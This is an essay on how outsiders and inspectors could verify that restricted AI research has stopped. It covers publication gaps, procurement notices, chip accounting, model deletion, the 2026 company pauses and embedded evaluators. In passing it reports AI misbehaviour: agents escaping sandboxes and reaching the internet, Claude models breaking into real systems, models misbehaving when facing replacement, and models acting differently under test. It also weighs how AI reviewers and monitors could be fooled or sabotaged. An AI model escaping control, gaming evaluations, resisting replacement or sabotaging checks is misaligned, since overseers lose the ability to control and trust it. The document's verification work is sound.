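Citations to a paper can rise after work on its method has stopped, because surveys and critics also cite old papers. The analyst has to separate papers that use the method from those that only mention it.

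### Testing whether a fall is real

Suppose a line averaged 20 papers a year, and in the second year after its sponsor left only 8 appear. If papers come out independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such events. The chance of 8 or fewer is:

P(8 or fewer) = Σ (from k = 0 to 8) e^(−20) × 20^k ÷ k! ≈ 0.002

That is about 0.2%, or one year in 500, so the fall is very probably real.

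However, papers are not fully independent. A laboratory may send five to the same conference, which makes yearly counts vary more. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, equals the average. If the variance is three times the average, the chance of 8 or fewer papers is about 4% under the negative binomial distribution, a standard formula for bunched counts. The variance in the baseline years shows which assumption is closer.

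An analyst who watches 500 such lines should also expect about one false alarm a year at the 0.2% level. A line may shrink because its whole field is shrinking, so the analyst needs a similar field for comparison, as in the stem-cell studies.

Even if the fall is real, the count of 8 doesn't show whether the researchers stopped, moved to a secret project or gave the work a new name.

### What following the authors adds

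Suppose 24 people regularly wrote the line's papers. Earlier records show that about a fifth of such authors stop publishing within two years for ordinary reasons, such as retirement or a job in industry. About five of the 24 should therefore go quiet anyway. Here are three invented outcomes, all consistent with the same fall from 20 papers to 8:

| Publishing on other subjects | Publishing similar work under new terms | No longer publishing | What it suggests |
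|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 5 | The line ended and people moved on |
| 5 | 14 | 5 | The line continues under another name |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | Secret work, or employers that do not publish |

If authors stopped publishing independently of one another, the chance that 16 or more would stop is about one in a million. That rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show that the work continued in secret, because one company could have hired the whole team or one laboratory could have closed. The next step is to find out where the 16 went. If they scattered to a dozen companies, the project has probably ended. If most of them still work together at a government laboratory, it is more likely that the project continued in secret, though the laboratory may have given them a different secret project.

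Following people is slower than counting papers and easier to get wrong. Many researchers share a name, and some change theirs. An analyst who confuses two people can raise a false alarm and bring suspicion on an innocent person.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

The best-known inference from missing papers concerns research that the Soviet Union had itself set aside. In 1940 the physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Soviet nuclear research stalled after Germany invaded in 1941, and Flyorov trained as an air force engineer.

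In 1942 the Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects, and he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery of spontaneous fission also helped convince the Soviets of this, according to a recollection by Igor Golovin, a colleague of the physicist Igor Kurchatov, that the bookseller Ptak repeats.

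Flyorov sent Kurchatov, his former supervisor, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. He warned that if the West got the bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. The authorities brought him back to nuclear research in 1943, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

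The Wilson Center's introduction to a later letter by Kurchatov says that Stalin acted after prodding from his scientists and intelligence reports on the secret British and American project. Flyorov, whose letter is sometimes credited in popular accounts with starting the Soviet bomb programme, was one of several scientists who argued for the work, and the spies had more direct evidence than a gap in a journal.

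The silence that Flyorov noticed had begun as a private arrangement between physicists. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold fission results. He failed when a French team published evidence that a chain reaction might be possible, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and held back the rest.

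The American government took no part in this censorship, and its uranium committee was doing very little. In the summer of 1940, anyone who inferred a large American bomb project from the missing papers would have been wrong. Flyorov made the same inference in 1942 and was right, partly because the American effort had grown by then.

The censorship may have alerted Flyorov to the American work, but it revealed very little about how to build a bomb and hid one of the most useful results. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and they kept this secret. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly ruled carbon out and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

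### Why silence says less today

Silence is a strong clue to secret work only when people would normally publish. The calculation for Iraq's obstruction also applies here. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that secret work exists. If secret projects go silent 90% of the time and ordinary ones 10% of the time, silence raises the chance to 90%. But if ordinary projects go silent 75% of the time, it raises the chance only to about 55%.

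Leading AI companies are closer to the second case. OpenAI published the size and design of GPT-2 in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method. DeepMind waited about a year before announcing Gopher. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold such information, so a method that disappears from a company's papers may have failed, or it may have worked so well that the company wants to keep it secret.

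A change in publishing habits is more informative than silence alone. If a university group that publishes everything suddenly stops writing about one method but keeps publishing on its other subjects, an analyst should ask why. The same applies to companies such as DeepSeek that have described many of their methods in detail.

### How the nuclear agency reads journals

The IAEA routinely does this kind of reading. Software searches the web and collects documents for analysts to review and label, according to Parada and colleagues. Specialists then check the material before the agency combines it with governments' declarations and the results of its own inspections. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) describe efforts to combine many kinds of information so that the agency can be more confident a country has no undeclared nuclear work.

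*Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, a conference abstract by El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014), explains what the IAEA looks for in papers and patents. Analysts work out what technology a country has, map who works with whom, and compare the results with what the government has declared. They used Palantir's software to find links in several large databases. El Gebaly and colleagues consider patents an early sign because inventors often file them before publishing elsewhere. Outsiders get less warning, though, because patent offices usually keep an application private for 18 months.

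The IAEA found signs of undeclared nuclear activities in Egypt, for example, in documents published by current and former officials of the country's atomic energy authority. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004 and then inspected its facilities, according to the Arms Control Association. Egypt said that its work was peaceful and that it had interpreted its reporting duties differently from the agency. It had pursued nuclear weapons in the 1960s but made little progress, and it had no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

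The publications gave inspectors a reason to ask questions, but they had to visit Egypt to find out what the work was for. Goldschmidt (2009) later criticised the agency for dropping the case from its annual reports, which gave the false impression that the agency had resolved it. An analyst who relies on official reports can therefore wrongly conclude that a case is resolved when the agency has only stopped reporting on it.

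Scher thinks that the IAEA's practice would apply with little change to public AI research under an international ban. He expects it to work mainly against people who break the ban openly, for example by publishing their findings out of conviction. He is probably right about such people, but the wider comparison with the IAEA would hold only if the ban required laboratories to declare their research. Without declarations, an analyst could find a suspicious paper but could not show that a laboratory had failed to report the work.

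False documents are a growing problem for this method. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that mistakes and deliberate falsehoods can compromise the analysis of scientific literature. Parada and colleagues add that generative AI makes it easier to plant fake information in open sources. Honest researchers may also now write more papers with AI tools, so a rising number of papers could reflect faster writing rather than more research.

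### What Chinese military notices can show

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used procurement documents to study AI in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They sorted the notices with lists of Chinese keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed.

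The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. About three-quarters of the notices gave a price, and these contracts totalled $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military spending. The PLA published 1,039 of the notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although the study reports 16%. The PLA may have awarded more AI contracts, or only published more of those it awarded.

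McFaul and colleagues say that their data almost certainly understate the PLA's AI purchases, because they exclude classified documents. A company that does well on a public contract may also win later work that the PLA never advertises, so a supplier that disappears from the notices may have lost its customer or moved to unadvertised work. When the researchers grouped subsidiaries with their parent organisations, the number of repeat winners fell from 439 to 338. They still could not trace every owner, so a successor working through an unfamiliar subsidiary would be easy to overlook.

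The award notices contain little about the technology itself, so *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests in which the PLA invited companies to bid. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for software to create and detect deepfakes, or to find ships and submarines. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

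In an earlier study, CSET had also found PLA units and military laboratories working on undersea surveillance, so the interest has probably lasted. But a request shows only what a customer wanted, not that anyone delivered the system, that it worked, or that its makers built on earlier research.

Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique, because many were vague or combined several techniques. Their study therefore cannot show whether interest in a single method rose or fell. The original documents are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual requests because of their sensitivity, so readers cannot easily check the quotations.

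Procurement evidence is stronger when it matches something else in the baseline. If a new request repeats an unusual description of an abandoned system, and the winning company employs several of that system's authors, the analyst has a good lead on a successor.

### What hiring can show

Job advertisements can reveal a new team before it has produced anything. An advertisement that requires experience with a rare method is more informative than one for a "machine learning engineer", which could belong to almost any project. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 CSET brief by Sonali Subbu Rathinam and Ronnie Kinoshita, notes that existing measures often lump together AI jobs that need very different skills. Their method separates the jobs that involve developing AI from the rest, and CSET breaks down the results by US region.

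Regional totals of job advertisements are too coarse to reveal one small project. A large company's advertisements may reflect general growth, and some openings never lead to a hire. Advertisements are more useful when they name a distinctive skill and former members of the abandoned project start listing the advertiser as their employer on papers or professional profiles.

### Testing models for unexplained gains

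A successor that publishes nothing about its methods may still release a model. Outsiders can test the model and ask whether it is better than they should expect:

unexplained gain = measured score − score expected from known computing, data and methods

Testers predict a new model's score from earlier models whose ingredients they know. Suppose these predictions have typically missed by about 3 points in either direction (one standard deviation), and a new model scores 7 points above its prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a score at least that far above the prediction is about 1%. The result deserves attention, particularly if the gain is in the skill the abandoned research was meant to improve.

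Scher's example agreement would restrict both computing and research, so models should stop getting much better. An independent tester who found a large gain would have reason to suspect a violation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why large computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. If inspectors know that a developer has used no extra computing, they can narrow the search to its data and methods.

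An unexpected gain can have many innocent explanations, however. The developer may have distilled another model, cleaned up its training data, given the model more time to think, or accidentally trained it on the test questions. The prediction may also be wrong, because researchers cannot yet reliably forecast a model's abilities from what went into it. Looking inside the model would not settle the question either, since current techniques cannot reliably show how it works. Scher therefore treats an unexpected gain only as a reason to investigate further.

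Anyone who can run an open-weight model can see the network's design and check whether it includes an unusual component from the abandoned work. The weights show much less about how the developer trained the model, so work that continues an abandoned network design is easier to recognise than work that continues an abandoned training method.

A disappointing score is weak evidence that the work has stopped. Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it, and a developer may keep its best model private. Testing cannot detect a successor that keeps its whole project secret, because testers need access to the model. If governments require developers to submit models before deployment, testers can find a gain before the public gets access.

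## Checking that a known laboratory has stopped

Inspectors who can enter a laboratory can read its code, question its staff and check how its chips have been used, rather than infer its work from papers and job advertisements. No government has yet banned a line of AI research and sent inspectors to enforce the ban, so most inspection methods are still proposals. The closest existing example is the small group of outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit in the autumn of 2026.

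### Scher's catalogue of methods

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, Scher asks how governments could verify that research banned by an international agreement had stopped. He does not say which research a ban should cover. As an example, he uses a draft treaty that he and colleagues wrote in 2025 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under that treaty, a company like OpenAI could keep running its existing models but could not try to build stronger ones.

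Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own hidden data centres and good security. An established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, generally obeys the law but has the skill to do banned work alongside its permitted work. Academics and other people with few resources might continue the research out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

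Scher lists 28 methods of dealing with them. Eight, including whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, are for finding covert projects. Twelve apply to declared organisations, which are laboratories that inspectors know about and that have accepted monitoring. Five apply to declared chips, whose location inspectors know and whose use they can check. The last three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher ranked the methods in each group by his informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. He says he is uncertain how easy verification would be, and warns that some of the methods may prove undesirable.

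A known company is the easiest of the three violators to check, because it has an address, a payroll and a reputation to lose. But its lawful work resembles the banned work more closely than anyone else's.

### Auditors, records and signatures

The most direct method is to station full-time auditors inside the laboratory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in an AI company could attend meetings, read internal messages and ask researchers what they are working on. Being there every day may also help the auditor notice things that no checklist covers, such as a team that stops talking about its work.

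Auditors need no new technology, so they could start as soon as a company agreed or a law required it. Finding qualified auditors would be harder, since most people who could recognise a new training method work for AI companies. Their findings would be much less useful if the company decided whom they met, or if there were too few auditors to see more than a fraction of the work.

Companies may find it easier to accept a duty to keep records and hand over any that inspectors request. The records might include meeting notes, changes to code and lists of the jobs each cluster ran. The Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges states to declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors. Scher considers such records weaker evidence than resident auditors would provide, because inspectors see only what they ask for.

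A signed ledger would make the records harder to alter. Each time researchers change the code, the system calculates a short fingerprint of the new version and combines it with the fingerprint of the previous entry. Editing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an inspector who holds a copy of the latest one will notice. But the ledger can't show that the record was complete to begin with. Records are more convincing if they began before anyone expected an inspection, as the daily logs of South Africa's enrichment plant did.

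Laboratories could also register their research plans before starting work, as doctors do with clinical trials. Reviewers, or an AI system working for them, would reject plans that broke the rules. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations, but a laboratory caught doing unregistered work could also hardly claim that it had misunderstood the rules. However, nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to, and a project to make models cheaper to run may find a way to make them more capable. Registration could begin fairly soon, but someone would first have to define the banned research precisely enough for a reviewer to recognise it.

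Staff attestations are the cheapest of these methods and could begin at once. Perhaps five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for lying.

Scher thinks a highly competent violator would defeat this method. One reason is that a random sample of employees can easily miss the few who know about a banned project. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 employees know, and an inspector picks five signatories at random. The chance that none of the five knows is about 0.99⁵, or 95%, so all of them could probably sign in good faith. An attestation is stronger evidence if it comes from people who would have to know, such as those who decide which teams get chips.

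### Letting software read the code

A large AI company produces far more code than a few auditors can read, so Scher puts automated review at the top of his list for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all the laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation. For example, it might report that a file contains a new training algorithm, without showing them the file.

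Inspectors would have to know that the system had seen all the code, including any the company had not volunteered. They would also have to trust the system, which could lack the skill, be tricked or even sabotage the check. Programmers already use AI tools that look for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them for this purpose. Nobody has shown that an adapted tool would work against a company trying to mislead it.

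The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how reliable AI reviewers are today. Two staff members of METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Working out why hundreds of agents attacked a company is probably harder than spotting a banned algorithm, but the experience is a reason to use AI reviewers to decide what people should examine and to let people make the final judgment.

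Even a good reviewer would produce many false alarms. If a compliant laboratory makes 10,000 code changes a week and the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors get 100 false alarms. A higher threshold for flagging changes would reduce that number, but would probably also miss more real violations.

### What the chips can show

Chips can be checked somewhat as nuclear inspectors check uranium, by comparing what a cluster could have done with what its owner says it did:

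unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − recorded idle time

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training the 100-billion-weight model described earlier would use about 4.1 million of them, which would be very hard to hide in the accounts. But chips break, wait for data and run at varying speeds, so the accounts will never balance exactly. If they are accurate to within 2%, up to 144,000 chip-hours could be missing without giving anyone grounds for suspicion. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study would have fitted within a limit of 10²¹ FLOP, which is about 200 times smaller.

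Such accounts could therefore confirm that a company had not restarted a huge training run, but not that it had given up small experiments. To look for those, inspectors could take snapshots of randomly chosen chips at random moments. If banned work takes up a share s of the chip time, the chance that at least one of n snapshots catches it is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If eight of 10,000 chips are running a banned experiment, s is 0.0008. With 300 snapshots, the chance of catching them is only 21%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,700. Software could easily take that many. Recognising a banned experiment in a snapshot is harder, because it uses the same operations as permitted work.

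One of Scher's proposals uses declared chips to expose research done elsewhere. A team with a small secret cluster can invent a new method, but training a leading model with it on eight H100s would take decades. The team will therefore want a large cluster, and under a serious agreement inspectors would be monitoring nearly all of those. Anyone training a model above a certain size on a monitored cluster would have to submit the code, and reviewers would compare its methods with those already known.

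In a hypothetical case, the reviewers find an unfamiliar rule for adjusting the weights, with constants set to several decimal places. Researchers normally find such values through many trial runs. If the laboratory's registered plans don't mention the rule and its logs contain no trial runs, inspectors have good reason to ask where the trials took place. The explanation may be innocent, since the rule may come from an old paper that the reviewers overlooked.

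This check would miss a method that a violator both developed and used in secret data centres. It would still limit the violator to the computing power it could hide, which matters a great deal if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some methods provide most of their benefit in very large runs. Reviewers can read training code today, but they would also need proof that the chips ran the submitted code. Scher counts chip-use verification among the methods that need the most development.

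His list contains several other ways of monitoring declared laboratories and chips:

| Method | What inspectors would see | What would undermine it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on work devices | What staff do on them, mostly in automated summaries | Work on other devices | Common in companies, though without outside inspectors |
| Secure workplaces without personal devices | Who enters and what they use inside | Work done elsewhere | Common in secret government work; a burden on researchers |
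| Review before publication | Results that a laboratory wants to release | Results that nobody submits | Nuclear and patent law offer precedents |
| Monitoring what people and agents ask AI models to do | Requests that look like banned research | Disguised requests and unmonitored chips | Companies screen requests already; proving full coverage is hard |
| Review of training data | Whether the data breaks agreed limits | Improvements that are hard to define or detect | Needs more research |
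| Classifying jobs by power and memory use | Patterns typical of experiments | Permitted jobs that look the same | Cloud companies detect cryptocurrency mining in a similar way |
| Chips that run only approved models | Which models are running | An approved model that is more capable than testers thought | Needs more research; copy protection has a poor record |

Scher also includes training for researchers, tests for unexplained gains in ability, and checks on chip designers and factories. The last of these would matter only if a ban covered research on better chips.

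Some of this monitoring would take a lot of computing. OpenAI monitors its own models during much of their training, and it estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If an inspection body repeated the work independently, the total computing needed for monitoring might double.

### Destroying a model

A sponsor that wants to show it has finished with a model can offer to destroy it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models they built from data they had misused. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms and confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. A 2023 face recognition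 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell outside firms to delete what they had made from its images.

An order like this establishes that a named company has sworn to the deletion and can face penalties if it lied. This gives some assurance, because executives rarely want to risk prison to keep an old model, but it still relies on the company's word. The orders also do not end the research. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new face recognition model that used none of the app's photos. The FTC wanted to take away what the company had gained from misused data, and had not tried to stop its work on face recognition.

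An inspector who watches the deletion can confirm that the file is the right model by comparing its fingerprint with the one in the training records, but can't confirm that it is the only copy. Suppose another copy could be in any of 20 places, such as backups, laptops and cloud accounts, and the inspector is 99% sure that each one is clear. If those judgements are independent, the chance that there is no other copy is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Searching for the fingerprint will find only exact copies. Developers routinely compress models to save memory, which changes the fingerprint completely, so even an honest company could overlook a compressed copy.

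A company that keeps the data, the code and the chips can also retrain the model, which would take 17 days in the earlier example. Deletion is most convincing when the model was expensive to train and its owner has given up the means to train it again.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Some of its models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

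Preserving a model's weights lets inspectors compare them with a suspicious new model to see whether someone built it from them, which is impossible once the only known copy is gone. But someone could steal the preserved model, or its owner could decide to use it again. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key between the company and an inspector would stop either from opening the file alone. Like a witnessed deletion, though, this would deal only with the copy they both know about, and others might exist.

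### The pauses of 2026

The halts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were voluntary, and neither company had promised to let anyone verify them. They still show what an outsider can and can't find out:

| Halt | What the company said it had stopped | What outsiders could confirm | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | Only that it had made the announcement | Job logs from its research clusters |
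| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Only that it had made the announcement | The same logs, and records of internal use |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests by outside organisations | The halt, if the testers were willing to talk | The testers' own records |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | That the model never went on sale | Nothing more for the release; logs for any further internal work |

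After the August announcement, Yicai reported users' complaints that outsiders had almost no way to check OpenAI's claim to have tightened its security. Some suspected that a safety pause could serve as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but outsiders would need internal records to distinguish a real safety pause from such an excuse.

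OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. For those three weeks, anyone relying on the company's statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Public accounts also leave the start date unclear. NDTV dates the incident that caused the pause to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun around 20 September.

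OpenAI described much of what it had done before restarting. It set AI agents to attack its own research systems, and they escaped from closed environments, moved between machines and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company says it repaired these flaws. According to the Tribune, it also says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, found several more vulnerabilities. They could therefore confirm that the systems had weaknesses, but this doesn't show whether training had stopped.

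OpenAI's own people also decided when the conditions for restarting had been met. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation may oversee it. This is more oversight than many companies have, but everyone involved belongs to the organisation that wants to proceed.

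Anthropic's halt was easier to check because it involved outside organisations. Three of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations, and Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running more of these evaluations until it had changed the controls. It described the changes on 31 August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Each organisation knew whether its own tests had stopped and had records to prove it, whereas outsiders have no such evidence when a company pauses work done entirely on its own chips.

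Lawsuits may eventually reveal some records. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case gets as far as requiring each side to hand over documents, logs from the summer could become evidence, but long after anyone needed to know whether the pause was real.

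### How far embedded evaluators have got

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing yet to Scher's resident auditors. They work inside a company for weeks or months and can see material that it does not publish. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit some and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Later that month the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

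*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between evaluating a company's systems against a standard and verifying the company's claims. Checking a pause is a form of verification, and it is easier than evaluation in one way, because an auditor can find out whether a training run took place without predicting how a model will behave. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research on how hard it is to ensure that test results are a good guide to a model's behavior outside the test.

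Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work. The six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

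The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of their networks). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when they really matter. Not seeing the architecture may be a minor restriction for most questions about risk, but it would be a serious one if the abandoned research were itself a network design, such as latent reasoning, because evaluators could not confirm from the training records alone that a company had stopped using it.

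Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish its review. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

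Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since it would spend most of its time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people with the job logs could still answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular training run had restarted.

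An earlier 11-week METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded programme, shows how much access can change an outsider's view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The researchers saw results from three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

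While METR was doing this work, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He had not promised that Anthropic would stop training, so the company broke no pledge by training the unreleased models. If he had made that promise, nobody outside the company could have discovered the violation from its products.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also checked one of Anthropic's judgements about itself. It agreed that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a second opinion is valuable, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

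OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will assess the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first visit lasts six weeks.

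OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI's attestation resembles Scher's staff attestations, but the company signs it rather than employees who might disagree with the company.

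thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause tomorrow, it would therefore be nobody's job to confirm it. METR might learn something by accident, because it will receive saved versions of the model from the large training run, and these may show when the run was active.

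A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI has made checking harder. In the autumn the company fired three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had led the 2025 appeal to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Balesni and Korbak believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs are likely to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

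### Objections to monitoring researchers

Monitoring would cover thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Software on their computers would record their work, and in the strictest version they could not take a phone to their desks. Scher replies that automated systems could do most of the reading and show a person only likely violations. Many companies already monitor their employees' devices. He adds that monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so the objections may weaken as agents do more of the research.

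This reply doesn't account for employers, who might also use the data. Balesni says former colleagues fear that OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If an employer could read the inspectors' logs, it could find out which employees had talked to the inspectors. Monitoring would then silence the people most likely to reveal a violation, so inspectors would have to keep their data from the company as well as the public.

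Companies object more strongly on grounds of trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that explaining exactly what had made the company's research faster risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His worry applies especially to abandoned research, because an inspector who learns a dangerous method to confirm that a laboratory has dropped it could then pass it on.

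Two measures could partly address this objection. Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work separate even from METR researchers on other projects, and automated code review could report a violation without revealing the code. The objection is weaker when an auditor only has to check whether work has stopped. METR could not fully explain why Anthropic's research was speeding up without describing its methods, but an auditor could report that a cluster had run no training jobs between two dates without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

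Governments could also misuse the system. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the dangers. An official might declare a critic's work illegal, or a foreign inspector might use a visit to spy. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches, and that a researcher's own government could supervise interviews. These safeguards would offer some protection against foreign inspectors but little against a researcher's own government. A government that abused its powers would probably welcome a treaty requiring it to keep a list of its AI scientists.

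## Finding undeclared projects

Resident auditors, job logs and code reviews help only at a laboratory that inspectors know about. To find a covert project, inspectors can search for its hardware (the chips and the buildings and power lines that serve them) or for the people who work on it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised AI development and sorts them by how much help the suspected country has to give. A government can use some of them, such as satellite images, by itself. Others work only if the suspected country lets inspectors in, or if countries have agreed on special features for the chips. A country hosting a covert project will help as little as it can, so the first lead usually has to come from the methods that need no help.

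Finding one hidden cluster shows that a country cheated, but searching can never prove that it has none, even if a thousand sites turn out to be clean. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the main challenges of checking compliance with AI agreements.

### Following the chips

Only a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, make new AI chips, so trackers have an obvious place to start. They can follow each batch from the factory through the server maker and any distributors to the customer, then visit the customer and count. The sum resembles the one that nuclear inspectors use for uranium:

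unlocated chips = chips made − chips counted − chips known to be scrapped

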